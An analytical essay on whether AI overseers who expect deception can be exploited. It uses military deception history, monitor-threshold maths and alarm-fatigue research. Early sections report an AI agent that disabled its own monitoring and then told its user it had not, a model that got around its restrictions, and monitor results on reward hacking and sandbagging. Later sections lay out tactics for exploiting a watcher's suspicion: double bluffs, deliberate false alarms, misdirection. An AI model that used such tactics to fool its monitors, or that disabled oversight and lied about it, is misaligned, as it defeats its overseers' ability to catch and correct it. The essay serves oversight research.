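# Whether suspicious overseers can be exploited by a deceptive AI

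## What is a suspicious overseer, and how could suspicion be a weakness?

A suspicious overseer has to judge whether an AI system is behaving as it should, and expects that the system may be lying. The overseer can be a person, an organisation or another AI system. Students of military deception have long doubted that expecting lies is purely an advantage. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, compared the target of a deception to the audience at a magic show, which knows that the magician means to fool it and watches closely. Heuer wrote that this alertness does the magician no harm, and that magicians commonly use it to control where people look.

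Richards Heuer wrote at the US Naval Postgraduate School about governments that deceive other governments. It is unclear whether the comparison applies to AI, and by late 2026 the question has become a practical one.

### Who oversees AI systems, and why they expect deception

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, have become the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual routine. After an agent has acted, a monitor reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do.

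*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four places a monitor can look: the model's internal computations, the "thinking" text it writes while working, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems.

Overseers have reasons to expect deception. GovAI reports that developers worry a model with the wrong goals could use its access to sabotage research into its own risks. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI developers, a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring counts as a "critical safety incident" if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that removed a program's monitoring while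 moving the program from one system to another, then told its user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The basic terms

Deception is an attempt by one party, the deceiver, to cause a false belief in another, the target, for the deceiver's own advantage. The purpose matters because an honest mistake can cause the same false belief. OpenAI's agent made a false statement, but it is harder to tell whether it deceived anyone. The company thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, and ABC News reported that there was no satisfying explanation yet. Overseers will see many cases like this one, where they know what an AI did but not its purpose.

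An overseer raises a false alarm when it calls honest behaviour deceptive, and it misses when it calls deceptive behaviour honest. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns customers to expect both errors. It adds that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, but does not establish that the agent disobeyed.

How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of cases that are deceptive. If only one transcript in ten thousand contains a lie, most of the transcripts a careful monitor flags will still be honest.

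The last term is preconception, which means what the target believes before new evidence arrives. The more ambiguous the evidence, the more a preconception shapes what people see in it, and Heuer thought intelligence evidence was nearly always ambiguous. Deceivers take advantage of this by strengthening a belief the target already holds, which is much easier than planting a new one. Heuer drew here on the historian Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968 and found that 79% exploited the target's preconceptions.

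Suspicion is also a preconception. If a target is convinced that the other side is lying, the other side may discover that belief and can then reinforce it like any other. Most of the worry about suspicious overseers follows from this.

### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose an intelligence officer has 100 reports to read. An enemy planted ten of them, and the other 90 are genuine. The officer scores each report by how doubtful it looks and flags those above a threshold. Then a superior warns the officer that the enemy is planting reports. The warning makes the officer more suspicious but provides no new way to tell which reports are planted, so the officer lowers the threshold while the scores stay the same.

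| | Planted reports flagged (of 10) | Genuine reports flagged (of 90) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer before the warning | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Same officer after the warning | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| An officer who is better at spotting planted reports | 8 | 9 | 47% |

The warning lowered the officer's threshold, the amount of doubt needed to flag a report. The officer now catches three more planted reports but also flags 21 more genuine ones. The third officer instead has better discrimination, meaning that planted and genuine reports look more different to that officer.

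Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the officer's AUROC is about 0.82 both before and after the warning, and the better officer's is about 0.93.

Tests of AI monitors measure how well a monitor tells bad runs from innocent ones separately from how readily it raises an alarm. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research problems. The best monitors' AUROC, a score that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, was 0.96 for reward hacking, where an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, and 0.91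 for sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could. When METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs set off an alarm, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. Accepting alarms on 20% of innocent runs would raise the catch rate without making the monitor any better at telling the two apart.

A lower threshold can still be the right choice. For each of the three extra planted reports caught, the officer wrongly doubts seven more genuine ones. That is worthwhile if one planted report could lose a battle, but not if the genuine ones hold the only warning of an attack. OpenAI made a choice of this kind in 2026, after a model built for very long tasks got around its restrictions during internal use. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the first version of the new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and users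 could resume the model's work when the monitor had stopped it for no good reason. OpenAI has since been tuning the system to interrupt less "without weakening the safeguards". Moving the threshold can't achieve both, so the monitor has to get better at telling misbehavior from acceptable work.

### Five ways suspicion can hurt

Suspicion can do damage in at least five ways besides causing extra false alarms. If false alarms were the only problem, an overseer could pick a threshold by weighing them against the extra catches.

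The target may look in the wrong place, which is what magicians rely on. Attention is limited, so a target who has decided where the trick will happen has less left for everywhere else. For example, an overseer who felt sure that an AI's deception would show up in its written reasoning might check its actions less carefully.

The target may reject true evidence as planted. Whaley found ten cases, recounted by Heuer, in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The targets believed all five fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five genuine leaks as fakes. They were right in one case out of ten, when guessing would have been right in about five. These cases show that armies have dismissed an enemy's real plans, but ten cases from different wars and armies prove little about how often this happens.

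People may stop responding to alarms after repeated false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Heuer thought an attacker could produce this effect on purpose by provoking a watch office (a staff that looks out for signs of attack) into issuing several warnings when no attack was coming. People would then be more sceptical of the next warning.

Suspicion can also spread until the target trusts none of its sources and cannot act. Once an analyst assumes deception, they can make almost any evidence fit, by treating a source's errors as lies and its accurate reports as a way to build credibility for a later lie. Heuer described the assumption as "almost immune to disconfirmation" and thought this problem plagued the CIA when it tried to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence, was genuine.

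The remaining danger is the double bluff, in which the deceiver tells the truth and expects the target to take it for a lie. Suppose a general always believes the opposite of what the enemy announces. An enemy who plans to attack in the north can then fool the general by announcing that plan. The trick depends on the general predictably reversing the enemy's statements. A general who ignored the announcements would learn nothing from them, but could not be misled by them either.

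### Harm that a deceiver arranges, and harm that the target does to itself

Some of these failures require an enemy who knows the target is suspicious and exploits it. A double bluff requires someone to plan it, and a magician's audience looks the wrong way because the magician has planned for it. The other failures can happen without a deceiver. A watch office can wear out its listeners with honest mistakes, and an agency can convince itself to distrust a good source without its enemies knowing.

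Israel made another self-inflicted error in November 1977, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he intended to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an Egyptian attack, but the offer was sincere. Heuer suspected that such errors are common but seldom heard of, because historians are less likely to study a deception that never took place than one that worked.

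Whaley's leaked plans are a less clear case. The four armies whose genuine plans the enemy dismissed had lost them through serious security breaches, and were saved because the enemy was suspicious. But an attacker who noticed this pattern could start leaking real plans deliberately to induce the same error.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. A target who faces a clever deceiver may gain by hiding its suspicions or varying its checks unpredictably. Neither would help the officer with 30 needless flags, who needs better evidence. The difference also affects what counts as proof. A monitor that overwhelms its human reviewers with false alarms shows that suspicion has a downside. Showing that an AI system had exploited that suspicion would require some sign that the system had worked out what its overseers expected and acted on it.

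### The case for more suspicion

Many people who study espionage would say that too little suspicion is a greater danger than too much. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that intelligence agencies should check AI systems repeatedly, as they do trusted insiders, because trusted insiders have done enormous damage. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means, and his colleagues missed the warning signs or explained them away. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy inside Britain's MI6, rose to run the section responsible for catching Soviet spies. Graves expects most oddities found in AI systems to have innocent explanations, but still wants the checks done.

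Heuer's own figures support this side as well. In Whaley's cases, 91% of attempted deceptions succeeded, although every target had received some kind of warning. That rate probably overstates how often deception succeeds in general, since Whaley was collecting cases of surprise and deception, but it is hard to conclude from it that the targets were too suspicious. Sometimes targets would not doubt even when their enemy wanted them to. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had secretly turned, so that its other turned agents would look more reliable. The Germans went on believing that the man was loyal, however blatantly he behaved.

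Heuer suggested that people might doubt too little because taking deception seriously undermines whatever evidence an analyst has and makes a useful conclusion harder to reach. Analysts and decision makers therefore often avoid considering it. He found no agreement among American intelligence officers and observers on whether analysts were too alert to deception or not alert enough, and he saw no objective way to measure this.

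The spy cases leave open what kind of suspicion would have helped. According to Graves, routine monitoring did not catch Hanssen. The FBI identified him after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. The investigation of Ames relied on his finances, reports from other sources and an inquiry across several agencies. Hanssen could not control what a Russian source handed over, and charm, which might sway a polygraph examiner, does not change bank records. But someone still had to be suspicious enough of Ames to examine his finances.

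## How have deceivers used an enemy's expectation of deception?

A warning to watch for deception rarely identifies the false reports, so analysts have to decide for themselves what to disbelieve. Heuer argued that they will often disbelieve true reports and believe false ones. Evidence tends to look suspicious when it contradicts what an analyst already believes, so if a deceiver has been encouraging a mistaken belief, the analyst will tend to distrust the true evidence against it.

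### How alertness can protect a mistaken belief

Heuer argues that an analyst who expects deception becomes more sceptical of all the evidence and so relies more on preconceptions, which being alert doesn't make any more accurate. The analyst must still decide which reports are false, and will almost certainly pick the ones that contradict those preconceptions.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance the enemy will attack in the south and a 20% chance it will attack in the north. A source then reports troops gathering in the north. An honest source would send that report 80% of the time before a northern attack and 10% of the time before a southern one. An analyst who trusts the source and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, should now put the chance of a northern attack at 67%.

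Now suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy controls the source, and that a controlled source would send this report half the time regardless of where the attack was coming. The same report then raises the estimated chance of a northern attack only to 35%. If the analyst is 80% sure that the enemy controls the source, the estimate is 25%, hardly more than before the report. The analyst is right to discount the report this much if the suspicion is accurate, but an analyst who is too suspicious will stay close to the original belief even when honest evidence points against it.

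Discarding only the reports that don't fit does more damage. Suppose two equally strong reports arrive from honest sources, one indicating an attack in the north and the other an attack in the south. They should cancel out and leave the chance of a northern attack at 20%. An analyst who dismisses the northern report as a plant but keeps the southern one will put the chance at 3%, becoming much more confident even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

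Heuer drew mainly on laboratory psychology. In experiments from the early 1970s, people who received partly reliable evidence tended either to treat it as completely reliable or to give it no weight. A suspicious analyst may therefore discard a doubtful report that deserves some weight.

Suspicion can also come too late to undo the effects of false information. In a 1975 experiment that Heuer described, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, then gave them scores unrelated to their performance. Even after the psychologists explained that the scores were fake, the scores continued to influence how people judged their own ability. Heuer inferred that a double agent's reports might go on influencing an intelligence service even after it learned that the enemy controlled the agent.

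The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. His findings support the claim that preconceptions usually outweigh contrary evidence. In all five cases, analysts and decision makers discounted specific signs of a coming attack because the signs conflicted with their broader beliefs about what the enemy would do. However, Heuer pointed out that Ben-Zvi had left out the occasions when someone saw alarming signs and correctly dismissed them as a bluff.

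This is decent evidence that people cling to their beliefs, but weaker evidence that alertness to deception makes them cling harder. None of the experiments Heuer described compared analysts who had been warned about deception with analysts who hadn't. He also conceded that it is hard to show that any particular historical misjudgement had a mainly psychological cause. He thought alertness was useful up to a point, because an analyst who has never seriously considered deception may notice overlooked evidence just by considering it.

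### Why people see deception that is not there

An alert analyst may also find a deception when nobody is attempting one, partly because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Successful deceptions are easier to remember than campaigns without deception, so analysts who know this history will tend to overestimate how common deception is.

Deception is also a satisfying explanation because it gives every odd detail a purpose. Governments often do puzzling things because someone blundered, ignored an order or followed standard procedure where it didn't fit. Outsiders usually have no evidence of this, and they find it unsatisfying to conclude that an event has no particular meaning. Detecting deception can also help an analyst's reputation. Heuer noted that intelligence officers, especially those in collection and counterintelligence, often took it as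 a sign of penetrating analysis.

People also tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Heuer saw a version of this among CIA analysts who worked on Soviet-Chinese relations. The Soviet specialists tended to attribute Chinese actions to the nature of the Chinese, and Soviet actions to circumstances that constrained the Soviets. The China specialists did the reverse. Someone who thinks an enemy is devious by nature will expect it to deceive, and may not ask whether it had any reason to do so this time.

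Heuer did not think these tendencies always prevail. An analyst may know many stories of deception and still feel that it couldn't happen to them.

### Magruder's principle and the two types of deception

Magruder's principle, named after the Confederate general John Magruder, is the rule that it is easier to strengthen an enemy's belief than to change it. A general planning a surprise can attack in the obvious place after persuading the enemy to expect something else, or attack somewhere less obvious while encouraging the enemy to keep expecting the obvious attack. Heuer thought the second kind of deception seldom fails, because the enemy will explain away any leaks about the real plan. The same stubbornness hinders a general who has to change the enemy's mind. The principle also applies to suspicion, because an expectation of trickery is itself a preconception.

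Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) distinguished two types of deception in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*. One adds doubt by making several possibilities look plausible, so that the target delays or spreads its forces thinly. The other misleads by making the target confident of a single wrong answer. Whaley (1969) wrote in *Stratagem* that the ultimate goal was to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

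In the Second World War, the Allies relied heavily on adding doubt. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, they pretended to threaten Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Some of these threats convinced the Germans more than others, but together they helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans who could have fought in France. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies suggested other targets in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone the fake invasions. German testimony suggests that the Germans were confused about both where and when to expect an attack.

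Whaley's figures suggest that threatening more places makes a defender less likely to anticipate where the attack will come. Defenders anticipated the location in 23 of 49 operations when the attacker threatened only one place, eight of 30 with two places, four of 26 with three or four, and none of seven with five or more. Attackers who could arrange five threats may also have been stronger or better organised, so the number of threats may not explain the whole difference.

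Daniel and colleagues write that purely misleading deceptions are rare because a prudent commander seldom stakes everything on one possibility. Trying to mislead a careful target may only add to the target's doubts.

A deceiver who only wants to add doubt has less to do when the target already doubts all of its evidence. Such a deceiver can benefit even when the target knows that deception is going on, as long as the target doesn't know where it lies. Whaley listed four things a target can do in that position. It can act as though there were no deception and trust its own judgement, prepare for every possibility, choose at random, or panic. Whaley thought preparing for every possibility was sensible only if survival was at stake and the target was several times stronger than its enemy. Misleading a target by means of its suspicion takes more precision than adding doubt, because the target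 has to suspect the wrong thing.

### What the records of past battles show

Whaley collected 168 battles from 16 wars. The core was 68 cases from 1914 to 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He believed these were all, or nearly all, such cases. He added 47 selected examples of surprise or deception on a smaller scale, and 53 battles chosen because they involved neither. He defined deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what happened to the victim, so a case could involve one without the other.

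The claim that 91% of deceptions succeeded comes from the 68 strategic cases. Whaley's main table, which leaves out one case he added late, has 56 deceptions, of which 49 (88%) brought surprise. The higher figure seems to include two deceptions about Germany's planned invasion of Britain in 1940, which he counted as successful even though there was no attack to surprise anyone.

Whaley's search method probably inflated both figures. Only six cases were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to find hidden deceptions, but only those that worked. If an enemy ignored a fake radio message and defended the right place, no source would report surprise and Whaley would have had no reason to look.

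Counting surprise as success also overstates how often deception works. Daniel and colleagues argued that a deceiver has to change the target's beliefs, then its actions, and then benefit from those actions. Attackers used deception in 28 of the landings from the sea that Whaley studied, and six of those still ended in defeat.

The evidence that bears most directly on suspicion is Whaley's set of ten attack plans that fell into enemy hands.

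| Operation | Plan that reached the enemy | Enemy's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 1917 | Fabricated | Genuine |
| St Mihiel, 1918 | Fabricated | Genuine |
| Alam Halfa, 1942 | Fabricated | Genuine |
| Sicily, 1943 | Fabricated | Genuine |
| Bavarian Redoubt, 1945 | Fabricated | Genuine |
| Warsaw, 1920 | Genuine | Fabricated |
| Belgium, 1940 | Genuine | Fabricated |
| France, 1940 | Genuine | Fabricated |
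| Soviet Union, 1941 | Genuine | Fabricated |
| German summer offensive in Russia, 1942 | Genuine | Genuine |

The enemies believed six of the ten plans, including all five fabrications. If they had been equally likely to believe genuine and fabricated plans, the six would have included all five fabrications about one time in 42. But Belgium and France faced the same German offensive in 1940, and their two entries may rest on the same captured papers. If they count as one case, the chance rises to one in 21.

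Selection bias is a bigger problem than chance, because Whaley drew these cases from battles that involved surprise or deception. An army that believes a genuine captured plan will usually be ready for the attack. Whaley's search would then have missed the battle unless the attacker had also tried some deception. So he could have found four rejections out of five even if armies usually believed the genuine plans they captured. Fabricated plans that fooled nobody may also be missing, because neither side had much reason to write about them.

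The table also doesn't show why the enemies reached their conclusions. Whaley thought this depended on whether the source seemed credible and whether the document fitted what the target already believed. Knowing about a trick seemed to give little protection against it. In the Sicily deception, British intelligence let the Germans find a corpse carrying false papers. This was a variation on the Gaza deception, in which a British officer dropped a haversack of false papers for the Turks to find. A Roman author had described a similar ruse in the first century.

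Whaley later enlarged the collection to 232 battles in 20 wars, up to 1973. In 110 of its 131 deceptions, the deceiver played to what the enemy already believed, and surprise followed in 106, or 96%. Surprise also followed in 17 of the other 21, or 81%. This comparison is the main numerical support for Magruder's principle. A gap that favours the principle this much would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but it rests on only eight failures, four in each group.

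These battles are not a random sample, and some deceptions that failed quietly are probably missing. If historians had overlooked 21 failures among the deceptions that played to the enemy's beliefs, and none among the others, the gap would disappear. Historians could also have missed failed attempts to change the enemy's mind, since an enemy who never noticed a clumsy attempt would leave no record of resisting it. Omissions of that kind would make the true gap larger than the recorded one. Researchers also classified these deceptions when they already knew how the battles had ended, and once an army has been surprised, it is easy to find some earlier belief that the deceiver seems to have played to.

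Even a perfect version of this data would tell us little about suspicion, because it records whether a deception matched the enemy's beliefs but not whether the enemy expected to be deceived. Whaley came closest to addressing this when he concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception themselves. The British were among the best deceivers of the war, but Hitler kept them expecting an invasion for more than a year after he had given up on one. By Whaley's estimate, this tied down some 25 British divisions for about 18 months.

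Whaley thought that analysts who attributed every confusing signal to random noise made it easier for deceivers to manipulate them, so he did not conclude that targets should be less suspicious.

### Whether the deceiver exploited the suspicion

On 10 January 1940 a German light aircraft strayed off course and came down in Belgium. One of the men aboard was carrying part of Germany's plan to attack in the west, and Belgian soldiers seized the papers before he could burn them all. Some officials in Belgium, France and Britain suspected that Germany had planted the papers. Such a ruse would have made little sense, because a neutral Belgium that feared an attack was more likely to turn to France and Britain for help.

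Whaley recorded the plan as rejected, but the reaction was more complicated. Belgium warned its neighbours and put its army on alert, and France moved troops towards the border. Hitler postponed the attack, and the Germans then adopted a different plan, with the main attack through the Ardennes forest. By the time they attacked in May, an army that fully trusted the captured papers would have been preparing for the wrong offensive. The papers did meet with suspicion, but the Germans did not exploit it. The crash was an accident, and it alarmed them.

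In 1941 Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. Accurate information was available. In late May an informant told the Associated Press bureau chief in Berlin that German troops would march into Russia at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, and they invaded that day. Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into its war, and he dismissed a report from a source inside the German air force as disinformation. Some earlier warnings had also named dates that passed without an attack because Hitler had postponed it.

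Germany was deceiving Stalin at the time by passing off the troops on his border as part of an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. According to Daniel and colleagues, the Germans also exploited his belief that they would never attack without first issuing an ultimatum. This deception didn't require Stalin to distrust the British, but his distrust protected it by giving him a reason to reject warnings that could have exposed it. This closely matches Heuer's description of a suspicious target who rejects true evidence because it conflicts with a belief the deceiver has been encouraging.

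The Normandy landings are a much clearer case of exploitation. The Germans expected the main invasion at the Pas de Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest. The Allies encouraged this belief with simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, bombing, rumours and false reports from agents. They also planned to explain the Normandy landings as a preliminary to a larger attack. Three days after the landings, a double agent the British called Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion, meant to draw their reserves away before the decisive assault. Allied codebreakers were reading German messages, so the planners could check whether the Germans believed the story.

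Hitler and his commanders kept powerful forces waiting near Calais. Daniel and colleagues put the delay at six weeks, while Whaley counted 19 divisions held there until 66 days after the Normandy landings. The landings should have been overwhelming evidence against the German forecast of an attack at Calais, but the Germans could keep the forecast by treating them as a trick. Suspicion was not the only reason they were deceived. They had expected an attack at Calais long before Garbo sent his message, and they greatly overestimated how many troops the Allies had left in England. Without those beliefs, his warning of a feint would have been much less persuasive.

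That same summer in Italy, the Allies used the Germans' suspicion even more directly. Field Marshal Harold Alexander had planned to attack the German defences known as the Gothic Line in the central mountains, while a deception led the Germans to expect the attack near the Adriatic coast. Then the Allies decided to attack near the coast after all, so the deception was now drawing German attention to the real target. Whaley reported that Alexander reversed its effect by deliberately disclosing the deception, which gave the Germans reason to think the threat to the coast was fake and less reason to defend the coast. Whaley counted this as a success.

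In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an attack, though nobody was exploiting Israel's suspicion. All of Heuer's reasons why people see deception where there is none fit this estimate. Egypt had taken Israel by surprise only four years earlier, so an example came easily to mind. The offer was extraordinary, and a hidden war plan would have explained it neatly. Because Sadat had ordered the 1973 attack, it was natural to see the offer as another hostile act, and easy to overlook that his circumstances might have given him reasons to want peace.

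The estimate may still have been reasonable. Israeli intelligence had missed one Egyptian attack and had good reason to ask whether it was about to miss another. The estimate was wrong, but that doesn't show that the evidence pointed the other way. The mistake did little harm, because Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, received Sadat in Jerusalem anyway, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. If Begin had acted on the estimate and refused the visit, Israel might have lost the treaty even though Egypt had deceived no one.

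## Can repeated false alarms wear down a watcher?

Israel's false alarm over Sadat's visit happened once and did little harm. Repeated false alarms are more dangerous, because they can cause a cry-wolf effect and wear a watcher down in other ways.

### How a watch office loses its audience

Watch office staff have learned the signs of an attack and rehearsed what one would look like, so an attack comes easily to mind and they tend to overestimate how likely it is. Heuer expected this to make them extremely hard to lull, but thought an attacker might instead provoke them into issuing false warnings. People would easily recall those false alarms, which would make them more sceptical of the next warning.

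Some scepticism after false alarms is reasonable. Suppose a commander thinks the office is equally likely to be good, with half its warnings coming true, or poor, with only one in twenty coming true. Its first warning has about a 28% chance of being true. After four false alarms, the office is probably poor, and its fifth warning has an 8% chance of being true.

The fifth warning may still be worth acting on. If an alert costs $10 million, an 8% chance of attack justifies it whenever being ready would prevent more than about $120 million of damage. The commander's mistake is to treat 8% as zero. Cynthia Grabo, who drew on 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), thought that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor, made in early December 1941, would probably have led the Americans to disperse their fleet.

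Besides eroding trust, repetition can cause habituation, in which the watcher gets used to a signal and stops noticing it, and so may not raise a warning at all. A watcher can also run out of money, staff or equipment while everyone still believes the warnings.

### The jamming before the Channel Dash

In February 1942 the German warships Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and Prinz Eugen sailed home from Brest, on France's Atlantic coast, through the English Channel. They had to pass British coastal radar, and suddenly jamming it would have given them away. Byford's *'Executive Fuller!'* describes how General Martini, the German air force's director of communications, gradually made the jamming longer and stronger over two weeks so that the British operators would get used to it. Some watch officers became suspicious, but others dismissed them as "scaremongers".

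Anyone who compares each day only with the day before is likely to miss a slow increase. Jamming that grew by 5% a day would double in about two weeks, but no day would look very different from the last.

Accounts of the jamming differ. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes a build-up over three days, while *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the British official naval history, describes intermittent jamming for some weeks. According to the US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception, the Germans jammed the radar at the same time every day and the operators blamed the atmosphere. That would have taught the operators to expect noise at that hour, which is a different trick from slowly raising the noise level.

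The jamming helped the Germans, but it explains only a small part of the British failure. It began at about 9:20 on the morning of 12 February, and according to *Coastal Warfare* the British did not think it particularly significant until it became continuous an hour later. They also overlooked German aircraft on their radar screens, because such sightings were common. When the jamming began, the ships had been at sea for more than ten hours. British aircraft should have found them during the night, but the radar failed on one of the patrols, and nobody sent a replacement or told the naval commander at Dover.

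One radar near Dover did track the ships through the jamming, according to the Royal Air Force's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022). It showed something moving at 25 knots, which staff took to be aircraft on rescue work. Igoe, a controller who came on duty later that morning, realised that 25 knots was far too slow for an aircraft and too fast for a merchant convoy, so he raised the alarm and sent two fighters to look. The staff had misread a clear signal, so habituation to the jamming can't explain their mistake.

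### The cost of staying ready

The Admiralty predicted early in February that the ships would come up the Channel, although it expected them to pass Dover in darkness. From 4 February Bomber Command kept 300 bombers at two hours' notice, which meant suspending major raids on Germany.

Four days later its acting commander, Jack Baldwin, wanted the bombers back. The Admiralty insisted a break-out was imminent, but Baldwin withdrew 200 bombers and put the rest on four hours' notice, without telling the navy or the other air commands. When the order to attack came, the first bombers took three hours to get ready. Byford thinks that if they had attacked even an hour earlier, some might have found the Scharnhorst stopped after hitting a mine.

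This failure occurred even though the warning was correct. Acting on it kept the bombers from work that Baldwin thought more useful. Governments face the same pressure on a larger scale when they call up an army. Grabo noted that mobilisation is expensive, disrupts the economy, alarms the public and might even provoke an attack the other side had not yet decided to make.

### Attacks that kept not coming

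Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings of the attack came from a source high in German military intelligence, who was in contact with the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. His warnings were correct when he gave them, but each postponement made them look false. Grabo writes that the resulting disbelief extended to the final warning, and that the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

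This was a cry-wolf effect without a planned deception. It also shows why counting false alarms can be misleading. A warning may look false because the enemy changed its plans, or because the warning led to preparations that deterred the attack. An outsider would have trouble telling either case from a simple mistake.

Egypt's preparations for the war of October 1973 are the best-known example of deliberate false alarms. Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises, then sent the reservists home. Accounts of the war usually count about twenty such call-ups in 1973. In May, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put his forces on alert and mobilised some reserves, although his intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and estimates of the alert's cost start at about $10 million. In October, Egypt again presented its build-up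 as an exercise. Israel ordered a full mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack.

The exercises had made Egyptian troop movements familiar, and the May alert had cost money and made Zeira look like the better judge. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the Israelis had another reason to doubt the October warnings. They believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. They already held that belief in May, and it could have misled them in October even without the false alarms.

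The Americans misjudged the situation too, although they had no mobilisation to pay for. Heuer described a classified US review which found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's instead of going back over all the accumulated evidence. Analysts working this way would miss a gradual build-up for the same reason a radar operator might miss gradual jamming.

A natural response to 1973 would be to give more weight to specific signs of attack and less to general beliefs about the enemy. Heuer thought this might well be right, but warned that always doing so would produce more false alarms, which cause problems of their own.

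### When the watcher still responds

On the night of 17 August 1943 the RAF bombed Peenemünde, Germany's rocket research station on the Baltic coast. For some time beforehand, small groups of fast Mosquito bombers had regularly flown the same route to attack Berlin. People in the towns below had to run for shelter, and German fighters went up to defend the capital. On the night of the raid, eight Mosquitoes flew to Berlin again and drew 203 fighters after them.

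The RAF sent 597 bombers to Peenemünde. All but 26 attacked the target, and 40 were lost. A postwar German account claimed that without the ruse the defenders might have shot down another 160.

The US Army manual treats this, like the jamming at Brest, as a success for conditioning, but the Germans were still responding to alarms. They responded in force and went to the wrong place. The earlier raids on Berlin had been real, so those alarms had been true. If the raids had worn the defenders down, they might have sent fewer fighters to Berlin and had more left for Peenemünde. The British relied on the Germans being alert.

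### Do false alerts make surprise more likely?

The US Army manual cites a 1981 CIA paper, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, which counted how often false alerts came before a surprise. According to the manual, attackers achieved surprise in 92% of cases when they combined false alerts with other deception, and in 67% when they used deception without false alerts. But it then reports that surprise followed in all 23 cases that had both, so the 92% and 100% figures can't describe the same combination.

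The 67% is also too low. The CIA figures appear to come from Whaley's enlarged collection of 232 battles, in which 123 of the 131 deceptions led to surprise. Excluding the 23 cases with false alerts, 100 of the remaining 108 deceptions succeeded, or 93%. The manual probably mislabelled its figures. They are consistent if the 92% covers all battles with false alerts and the 67% covers all battles without them, whether or not the attacker used any other deception.

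| Battles | Share with surprise |
|---|---|
| False alerts, with or without other deception | 92% |
| No false alerts, with or without deception | 67% |
| Both false alerts and deception | 100% (23 of 23) |
| Deception without false alerts | 93% (100 of 108) |

On this reading, the gap between 92% and 67% overstates the effect of false alerts. The battles without false alerts include many in which the attacker tried no deception, and those would have produced fewer surprises anyway. When attackers did use deception, the surprise rate was 93% without false alerts and 100% with them. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

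The collection also leaves out cases in which repeated alerts kept a defender on guard and the attacker gave up, because there was no battle for Whaley to record. The figures are compatible with a cry-wolf effect, but they are weak evidence that false alerts add much to a deception already under way.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and computer security

Better evidence comes from places where people respond to alarms every day. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent, from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days. They checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms, and 89% were false.

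Those numbers measure how many alarms hospital staff face, but not whether the staff respond less as a result. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that the more alarms a nurse had recently heard that needed no action, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This fits alarm fatigue, although nurses who hear more alarms may also have more to do.

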